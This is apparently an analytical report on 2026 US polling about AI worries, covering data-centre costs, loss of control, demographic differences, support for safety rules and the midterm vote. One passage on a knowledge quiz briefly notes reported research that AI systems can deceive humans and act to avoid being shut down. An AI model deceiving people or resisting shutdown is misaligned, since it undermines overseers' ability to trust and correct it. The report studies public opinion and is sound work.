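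Other polls found even wider concern about bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Allwork.Space's *AI Data Center Boom Faces Public Backlash* (2026), 77% of Americans feared that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site that runs a regular poll with the firm TIPP, asked which effect of a large data centre nearby would concern people most. Of those polled, 37% chose higher electricity costs and 21% chose greater demand on the grid.

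In a January 2026 Politico poll of 2,093 adults, 29% named electricity costs as a drawback of building data centres, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Draeger, writing for RealClearPolling, concludes from these figures that electricity costs outrank even job losses as a worry about AI. But Politico's own account, *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026), makes clear that the question was about building data centres. A person could fear AI taking millions of jobs and still answer "electricity", since a nearby data centre isn't what would replace those workers.

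Respondents could probably pick more than one drawback, so the 29% is probably not the share who saw electricity as the biggest one. A repost of another Politico story in Viral Trends Report (2026) adds that 23% chose the cost to taxpayers. That brings the total for four answers to 97%, and the list also included noise and environmental damage.

More usefully, the same poll measured how support for a new data centre changed when it would raise people's energy bills. At first, 37% supported one in their area. Draeger reports that support fell to 23% when the project would add $5 to their monthly bill, and to 12% when it would add $50. It is much harder to weigh concern about loss of control against money in this way, because nobody gets a monthly bill for it.

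*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports polling in which the biggest question for many Americans was how a data centre might affect life in their community, so electricity bills may not be what bothers people most. People who dislike the idea of a huge windowless building near their home may say "electricity" because it sounds like a better reason, or because the pollster read it out first.

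Hardly any of these questions included losing control of AI as an answer, so they can't show whether Americans worry about it less than about their electricity bills. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, but it compared this concern with concern about other polluting industries rather than about other dangers of AI.

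In two polls, people rated energy or the environment on the same scale as other AI issues, and it ranked lower in both. In the AP-NORC poll, fewer people gave high importance to limiting environmental harm than to human control or workers. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* summarizes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, in which 61% were concerned about AI's electricity use, 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 77% about political chaos caused by rival countries. Electricity has become a bigger political issue since then, so the order may have changed.

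### Why rating scales make worries look alike

Survey questions that ask people to rate each concern separately tend to produce high numbers for nearly everything. When YouGov asked Americans in early 2026 about the effects of technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. It would be hard to set priorities from these results.

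Some polls make respondents choose between priorities. In September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to maintain a lead over other countries. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 73% chose safety and 23% chose the lead. AP-NORC's respondents, who could support both goals, were much more favorable to competing with China.

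Climate Power (2026), a US campaign group, let people pick several worries about data centres, and the top three answers were within five points of each other. It called utility costs "decisively the top concern" based on a four-point lead. When Issues & Insights allowed only one answer, electricity costs led by 16 points.

| Subject | People could endorse several | People had to choose one |
|---|---|---|
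| Misuse and autonomous AI | Majorities worried about both, and more about misuse (CBS News, September 2026) | 52% people using AI, 33% autonomous agents (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
| Safety and international competition | About 80% rate human control highly important, just under 50% competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026) | 73% safe development, 23% keeping a lead over other countries (Reuters, September 2026) |
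| Data centres near homes | 64% utility costs, 60% pressure to give up public land or farmland, 59% grid overload (Climate Power, February 2026) | 37% electricity costs, 21% demand on the grid (Issues & Insights, July–August 2026) |

*All samples are American. The questions in each row differ in wording as well as format.*

Ratings and forced choices each miss part of what people think. Suppose 100 people all rate their fear of misuse at 9 out of 10 and their fear of rogue agents at 8. A rating poll would report that 100% are concerned about each, without showing which they fear more. A forced choice would show 100% choosing misuse and 0% choosing rogue agents, which exaggerates a small difference and makes a serious fear look like indifference.

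The result of a forced-choice question also depends on how the pollster divides the answers. Issues & Insights listed electricity costs and demand on the grid separately, and together they got 58%. A pollster who split misuse into cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, but kept autonomous agents as a single answer, might well find agents ranked first even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Ratings sometimes distinguish between worries. In YouGov's survey, 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, about half the share concerned about privacy. People seem to rate a worry lower when they think it is unlikely. Similar ratings are therefore mostly a problem when comparing harms that people find believable, which seem to have included autonomous AI by September 2026.

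### One general unease or several fears

If the same people fear scams, deepfakes, layoffs and losing control of AI, the separate results may all be measuring one thing. The Clearer Thinking study tests this most directly. Travis M. reports that answers about all 16 concerns were positively correlated, at 0.48 on average, and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation.

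The two numbers reflect nearly the same finding. If 16 answers all correlate with each other at 0.48, the largest common factor accounts for roughly (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the total variation. But a correlation of 0.48 between two worries is moderate. Squaring it gives 0.23, so fear of AI scams explains less than a quarter of the variation in fear of superintelligence. The results are consistent with people having both a general unease about AI and specific fears on top of it.

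The common factor may also be partly an artefact, because some people express concern about almost anything a pollster mentions, which makes all the answers correlate. The Clearer Thinking list had only AI concerns, with no unrelated item like the one about aliens in YouGov's 2023 survey, so it can't distinguish unease about AI from a general tendency to worry or to tick "extremely".

Still, the connections also appear when questions use a different format. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May poll of 2,064 adults, found that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Those people were especially likely to think AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. Distrust could connect the two beliefs, since it would make many bad outcomes seem more likely.

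The best evidence that some of the worries are separate comes from data centres. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 US adult citizens from June and July. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. If both answers came from one general dislike of AI, they should have moved together.

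Expectations of harm also varied more with people's own use of AI than opposition to data centres did. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Opposition to local data centres was 64% among non-users and 60% among heavy users. People who like AI can still object to a data centre near their home as much as anyone else.

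No poll has yet produced an equally good comparison for loss of control. A poll would need to ask the same questions about rogue AI, misuse and jobs before and after an event such as the July 2026 break-ins, to see whether only the fear of rogue AI rose. Quinnipiac's question, which asked people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, can't show whether people fear rogue AI in particular, because someone with only a vague dread of AI would still have to pick one. They would probably pick whichever was easier to imagine, which for most Americans still seems to be a person with bad intentions.

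## Who worries, and where the worry comes from

The Americans who dislike AI most aren't always the ones most worried about losing control of it. Young adults have turned against AI faster than any other age group, but the people most opposed to building superhuman AI tend to be older. Pollsters rarely publish answers about loss of control by age, sex or party, so most of the evidence on who worries comes from questions about AI in general. None of it shows what causes the worry, because people who differ in age or party also differ in their jobs, the news they follow and how much they use AI.

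### Age

According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey with Bentley University, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Among all adults, the figure is 39%. The question was about AI's overall effect on society and didn't mention control.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 43% to 59%. On this question, which is also about AI in general, young adults are still less concerned than older people, but the gap has narrowed from 12 percentage points to 4.

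Young people stand out when pollsters ask about dislike of AI, but not when they ask about worry. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026 and subtracted the share of each group with a negative view of AI from the share with a positive one. The result for voters aged 18 to 34 was minus 44, among the lowest of any group. A few weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 35% of Gen Z were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers.

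The best evidence on loss of control, however, suggests that older adults are more cautious. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked about "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence. About 64% wanted it either never built or built only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. This group was older than average, with 45% aged 55 or over. The 16% who were happy for development to continue under current conditions were younger than average.

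The survey came before the sharpest drop in young people's opinion of AI, so they may have become more cautious since. But *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), still found that 35% of voters aged 18 to 34 would let AI companies write and check their own safety standards, compared with 15% of those 65 and over. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that 41% of adults under 30 have no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly. AIPI used online panels, so careless answers may account for some of the difference.

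### Sex, education and income

Women are more worried about AI than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI in general. The gap was smaller in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 survey. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of women and 45% of men in that survey put AI's risks to society in the top two of five categories. Bryson Gillette found that two-thirds of the people happy with the development of superhuman AI under current conditions were men.

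Education and income affect how much people like AI more than how much they worry about it. Micah Roberts, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey, says more educated people are less negative about AI. Upper-class voters and men over 50 had the most positive net ratings in that survey, at plus 2 each. Fox News found in April 2026 that 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favourable opinion of AI, while 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one.

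In a Quinnipiac poll, 39% of people with a four-year degree were very concerned about AI, as were 38% of people without one. Eom and colleagues also found almost no difference by education in how risky people thought AI was for society. Graduates were more excited about AI in the Quinnipiac poll (43% against 31%), so they seem to see more benefits without seeing fewer dangers. The share who were very concerned varied little with income up to $200,000 a year, then fell from about 40% to 31%.

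Roberts thinks the pattern has a lot to do with work, and that young voters and women under 50 are negative about AI because they fear for jobs. That is plausible for young people, since NBC cites Stanford research showing that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 16%, relative to other workers, in the industries most exposed to AI. The explanation fits graduates less well. NBC also cites an Anthropic report that found that more educated and higher-paid workers in exposed professions are at greater risk of losing their jobs, yet they like AI more.

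Which age group worries more about AI depends on the question. In the spring wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44% of adults aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30. But the under-30s were slightly more likely to expect AI to harm the country.

### Party

In less than two years, Republicans went from being less confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest to being more confident. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence hardly moved and stood at 46%. The latest wave surveyed 5,154 adults online and did not select them at random.

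The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the swap. Opinions of AI companies also shifted along party lines. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. If confidence in AI depends on who is in charge of it, the parties could swap again after the next change of president.

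Rutgers found that, despite the swap, majorities in both parties (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans) wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks.

The size of the partisan gap in worry is less clear. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI in general. The gap was smaller for those at least somewhat concerned (89% and 78%). Five months earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no gap in the share who saw AI as a high risk to society (49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans). Some of the difference between the two results may reflect a real change in opinion, but the wording and method also differed, and it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

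Democrats and Republicans differ less on catastrophe than on general concern. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That question covers any technology, including nuclear weapons, so the gap for AI alone could be larger or smaller.

### Use and knowledge

People who use AI every day are about as worried about it as adults overall. Rutgers found that half of adults and 48% of daily users were worried about AI in general. The share of adults who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, while the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%.

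In the Annenberg survey, more non-users than heavy users expected AI to harm the country. The gap was 25 points in summer 2026, up from 12 in the spring, when 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected harm. This seems to contradict the other survey, but they can both be right because Annenberg asked people to weigh AI's good and bad effects against each other. A programmer who uses AI all day may expect it to do more good than harm and still worry about it.

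Even the Annenberg gap doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because people who already like AI probably choose to use it more. But some users had little choice, since 31% of employed adults told Rutgers that their job required them to use it.

Knowledge of AI is the only characteristic with published figures on loss of control itself. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on which of 16 things AI can already do and sorted them into high, moderate and low scorers. It then asked whether possible effects of superhuman AI were good reasons for or against developing it.

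| Possible effect of superhuman AI | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become impossible to control (reason not to develop) | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Humanity may go extinct (reason not to develop) | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Whoever creates the technology gains concentrated power (reason not to develop) | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| AI solves all major scientific challenges (reason to develop) | 69% | 67% | 59% |
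| AI ends disease, ageing and death (reason to develop) | 55% | 60% | 55% |

*US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025. Shares calling each effect a good reason.*

People who scored high on knowledge were 25 points more likely than low scorers to cite losing control as a reason not to build superhuman AI. The gap was about the same for concentrated power, so people who know more seem to worry more about advanced AI in general rather than about control in particular. High and low scorers were much closer on the benefits, so high scorers were not simply agreeing with every statement.

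However, the test partly measures the worry it is supposed to explain. Respondents scored points for believing that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. Laboratory research supports those answers, but a respondent who believes that AI already resists shutdown has an obvious reason to fear losing control of it. Bryson Gillette could check for this overlap by dropping the two items and rescoring everyone.

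People's confidence that they understand AI is a poor guide to how much they know about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and adults overall got 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing at random.

People who say they know a lot about AI hold different views in different surveys. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. Support was higher still among people who work in AI, at 52%, but they have a professional interest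 in AI as well as more experience with it.

### Distrust of AI companies

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. A nearly identical share, 73%, were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but the two groups aren't necessarily the same people.

The 74% and the 73% needn't be the same people. At least 47% of the sample must have given both answers (74 + 73 − 100), and about 54% would have if the answers were unrelated. Quinnipiac's published results don't show the actual overlap.

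Changes over time are slightly better evidence. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points. Trust also fell among all adults, from 31% to 27%. Something else, such as a bad job market for graduates, could have caused both changes among the under-30s.

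Distrust could lead to fear of losing control partly because people doubt that companies will take precautions. In the Bryson Gillette survey, half of the Americans expected companies to build expert-level AI (AI that can work independently as well as skilled professionals) with minimal safeguards, and half thought serious harm was very likely without proper safeguards. Someone who holds both beliefs is afraid of AI partly because of who is building it, and might be reassured if a developer they trusted more were building the same technology.

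Voters distrust some AI companies more than others. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 voters, found a net favourability of minus 31 for OpenAI, minus 11 for its product ChatGPT, and plus 13 for Google, which also builds advanced AI. Voters have known Google for decades as a search engine, and many probably weren't thinking of its AI when they answered.

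Suspicion of AI companies' motives is more widespread. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of adults thought these companies were encouraging the use of AI in order to replace human workers. Liberals were more likely to think so than conservatives (86% against 74%). But a person could believe this and still expect AI to do exactly what its owners tell it to.

General distrust of institutions explains less of the worry. Eom and colleagues measured how much people trust science and support giving scientists a say in public decisions. Among those with the least regard for science, 53% saw AI as a high risk to society, compared with 48% of those with the most. The two groups differed much more on benefits, with 18% of the first and 37% of the second expecting AI to be highly beneficial. Distrust of science seems to be linked more to doubt about AI's benefits than to fear of its risks.

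Fear may also make people distrustful. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% of adults who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 20% of all adults. They may have stopped trusting people who told them not to worry, or they may have become concerned because they already trusted nobody.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of choice

Psychologists have studied for decades why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that, for a similar benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards that others impose on them.

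Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many characteristics. Two factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and deadly. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was high for those seen as new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

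Losing control of AI should rank very high on dread, since lack of control is part of its definition. The theory would also explain why people who use AI daily and people in both parties want strict regulation. But distrust of companies would explain that equally well, so the polls can't show whether dread or distrust matters more.

Unfamiliarity explains the worry less well. Gallup found that the share of Americans who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who thought it did more harm than good also rose. If people feared AI mainly because it was new to them, their worry should have faded as they got used to it. But Slovic's factor also covers what scientists understand. A person who learns more about AI may discover that researchers can't fully explain how the models work, and so may still see it as an unknown risk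 even as it becomes more familiar.

Some evidence suggests that people resent having AI imposed on them. In the Change Research survey, respondents from different age groups and both parties described in their own words how companies had forced AI on them through search engines and other products, and some had switched services to avoid it. Change Research doesn't report what percentage of respondents said this or whether they were more afraid of AI than others, so the survey doesn't test Starr's idea.

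Rutgers found stronger resistance to AI making decisions about people. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan or a college place, which prisoners go free early or which patients doctors treat first. Between 45% and 54% didn't want AI used in these decisions at all. These questions come closer than most poll questions to measuring concern about a gradual loss of control, although people may object only to AI making these particular decisions.

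### Vivid examples, news and film

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973). A few years later, Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did. Diseases actually killed about 15 times as many, but accidents get more news coverage.

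AI job losses may have become this kind of example. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses is smaller. But the two figures measure different things, because many people can know the same worker. If 0.3% of people had lost a job to AI and each respondent knew the work history of 100 people, about 26% would know at least one person who had (1 − 0.997^100). The respondents could all be right and still overestimate how common such losses are.

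Few people have a vivid example of AI escaping control. When Change Research asked voters how they expected AI to change things over the next five years, about one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or wealth going to the owners of AI. The other main worries were misinformation, declining human skills and the environment. The survey took place five months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins. Discussing the poll by The Argument, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters until they see them in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

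Much of the worry seems to come from outside people's own lives. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of adults saw AI as a high risk to society, 35% as a high risk to the average American and 24% as a high risk to themselves. Optimism about their own chances could explain why fewer people saw a high risk to themselves than to the average American, but not why more saw a high risk to society. People may be thinking of harms to elections or public trust, which they would mostly hear about from others.

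Social media, traditional news media and science communicators were Americans' top sources of information about AI in the Bryson Gillette survey. High scorers on the knowledge test relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, while low scorers relied on social media and traditional news. People who were happy with the current development of advanced AI were more likely than others to get information from AI companies. They may have believed what the companies told them, or they may have followed the companies because they already liked AI.

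People who have heard a lot about AI don't all share one view of it. In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy users and 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but 29% of heavy users expected it to harm the country, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Eom and colleagues found that people who paid attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technology were more supportive of industry funding for AI research than adults overall (60% against 52%). Graduates were as supportive as these news followers, so the result may reflect who follows such news rather than the news's effect on them.

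The influence of films is harder to assess. Fox News found in June 2026 that hardly anyone mentions science fiction when describing their feelings about AI, but people may not notice or admit where their idea of a rogue AI came from. The influence of warnings from AI leaders is also hard to measure with polls. A voter who distrusts those leaders might dismiss a warning as marketing, or take it more seriously because it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

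### Experts and the public

If people feared AI mainly because dread distorts their judgment, experts should be calmer than the public, as they were about nuclear power. In the studies Slovic describes, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

AI experts expect more harm from AI than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

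The question covered far more than loss of control. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, where a single bad train crash could kill 50 people. The institute's summary gives no estimate from the public for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly.

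Polls in which a quarter or more of Americans call extinction from AI "likely" don't show that the public is more alarmed than these experts, because the polls report a share of people and the experts' figure is a probability. If 27% of people think extinction is likely, the public's median estimate could still be 1%.

The public may expect less harm partly because it expects slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. People who expect AI to improve slowly have less reason to expect a disaster by 2050.

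## Policy support and voting

Large majorities of Americans want safety rules for AI, but very few choose a candidate over this issue. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates campaigned on data centres much more than on AI safety, and the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills.

### Support for safety rules

In September 2026, 86% of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, including 74% who thought it very important.

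Since 73% of the same sample were concerned about AI threatening human survival, at least 13% of adults must have supported the standards without sharing that concern. They may have wanted protection from scams or faulty medical software, or thought that any industry this powerful should have rules.

Many Americans would go further. Quinnipiac offered four views on what US AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while another 47% chose to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll from the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Quinnipiac's combined 77% for stopping or slowing down is higher, perhaps because it also asked about threats to human survival, which may have made people more cautious.

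These answers suggest that "even if it slows down AI development" is a weak test of support for standards. The phrase is supposed to describe a drawback, but most respondents want AI companies to slow down anyway. A harder test would mention something people would dislike, such as more expensive software or a longer wait for new medicines. Support for safety standards might well fall if the standards cost people money, as support for local data centres did in the January 2026 Politico poll.

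### Standards, bans and no regulation

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how voters chose between pairs of policies in its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, with 14% not sure. Standards also beat, by 66% to 21%, a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had shown that such systems would be safe. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

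Support for a ban therefore depends heavily on the alternative. A campaigner could truthfully cite the 63% of voters who chose a ban, while an AI company could cite the 21% who did so when offered milder options. AIPI interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. The 21% is also closer to the 30% who wanted to stop in the Quinnipiac poll, which offered milder options too.

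The question behind the 78% result includes no argument against regulation, according to the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Yet the report from AIPI, an advocacy group, describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". Under "no regulation", AI producers would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to stop their models from helping people make bioweapons and from evading human control. The question doesn't mention expense, delay or competition with China, so respondents had little reason to reject the guardrails.

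Other questions in the survey did include objections, for example that a safety review would create red tape and slow innovation.

| Proposal | Did the question include an objection? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | No | 86% | 6% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they can control it | No | 82% | 8% |
| A formal safety review before release | Yes | 65% | 19% |
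| Government testing for national security risks | Yes | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Yes | 55% | 26% |

*US likely voters, 10–11 June 2026, from the AI Policy Institute. For the first two proposals, the figures are for "agree" and "disagree".*

The objections can't account for the whole drop from 86% to 55%, because the proposals also differ, and some voters may dislike international agreements. Even after voters read the objections, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one each time. The majority for regulation is probably real, but asking about regulation without mentioning its drawbacks exaggerates the majority's size.

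AIPI asked voters whether they agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as systems become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 84% agreed. But the statement combines two claims and allows only one answer, so a voter who thinks the risk is small but sees no harm in Congress looking into it would probably agree. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how many voters think the risk is serious.

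Support for rules is also bipartisan, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards over no regulation. The parties' voters are close even on whether the federal government should block state AI laws. Only 16% of all voters, and 20% of Republicans, would block them. Half of all voters would allow state laws until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would allow them indefinitely.

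Most supporters of both parties want AI safety standards. That agreement might help a bill pass Congress, but it also gives voters little reason to prefer one party over the other because of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### Fear of extinction and political priorities

In The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, those who expected AI to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority. Overall, 27% of respondents thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly.

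That leaves about 2% who did both (27 − 25) and about 4% who ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely (6 − 2). So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 in 27), compared with 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6% of voters would have given both (0.27 × 6%), which is close to the actual 2%.

Rounding makes the comparison very uncertain. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Depending on the true figures, people who expected extinction could have been anywhere from about half to about three times as likely as others to rank AI highly. The overlap is also only about 60 respondents. But rounding doesn't change the main result that around nine in ten of the voters who thought AI would probably end humanity put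 at least two other issues ahead of it.

This may be rational. The question gave no time frame, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future and given priority to immediate concerns such as rent. Others may doubt that any government could prevent extinction, or see no difference between the parties on the subject. The 4% who ranked AI highly without expecting extinction may have been thinking about jobs or children's safety.

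Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in polls. But according to Jain, the polls didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority in the same way.

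Another result from the poll fits this view. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument considers the two industries already most exposed to AI. However, machines were replacing factory workers long before modern AI, so the answer about manufacturing may have little to do with AI.

The Argument ran its survey before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July and before the September warnings. If those events had made AI a leading issue, the election polls should have shown it.

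### What voters said in the midterms

In election polls, the share of voters influenced by AI or data centres ranges from 1% to 57%. The highest figures come from questions that let voters name several influences on their vote, and the lowest from questions that limited them to one. Lundry (2026) compiles many of these results in *Data Center Doldrums*.

| What voters were asked | Result | Poll | Reported by |
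|---|---|---|---|
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot: half of 1,952 registered voters, October | Lundry |
| Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% crucial or major | NBC News exit poll, November | Lundry |
| Did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot: the other half, October | Lundry |
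| How important were AI data centres to your vote? | About 25% "crucial" | AP Voter Poll, November | Lundry |
| Which issue was most important to your vote? | 3% data centres | TrueDot, October | Lundry |
| What drove your vote? | 1% AI | Cygnal, after the election | Mills |

*The questions are paraphrased.*

Sample size doesn't explain these differences. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). In the NBC poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial, close to the AP poll's 25%, and another 33% called them a major factor.

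The most useful evidence on wording comes from a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot split its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. The share answering "a lot" or "some" was 24 points lower in the second group. Lundry concludes that many people will say an issue had some influence if the question assumes it did, but will say it had none if given the chance.

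OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and some respondents may have said no just to finish sooner. But respondents were split at random, so the wording almost certainly caused the gap, rather than a difference between the two groups. NBC's question resembles the one that got 57%. If a yes-or-no question had reduced NBC's 56% by the same proportion, the result would have been about 32%.

Other issues ranked well ahead of AI. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. The economy was the top issue in Pew Research Center's pre-election survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found AI last on its list of voters' reasons (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

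Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the low figures are misleading. In October, 3% of voters told NBC that AI data centres were the country's most important issue, but hardly anyone would have said so in 2024. Many more named the cost of living, and anger about data centres may contribute to that concern, because voters expect them to raise electricity prices. This is a fair point about data centres, but it gives little reason to think that fear of losing control of AI influenced many votes.

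### Whether data centres stand in for AI

The exit-poll results that Lundry reports combine AI with data centres, so they can't show how many voters were thinking about losing control of AI. A voter who feared superintelligence and one who objected to a new power line could both have called the subject crucial.

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% AI harms, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. "AI harms" could just as easily mean scams or lost jobs as loss of control, so 15% is a rough upper limit on the share of voters whose answer reflected concern about losing control of AI.

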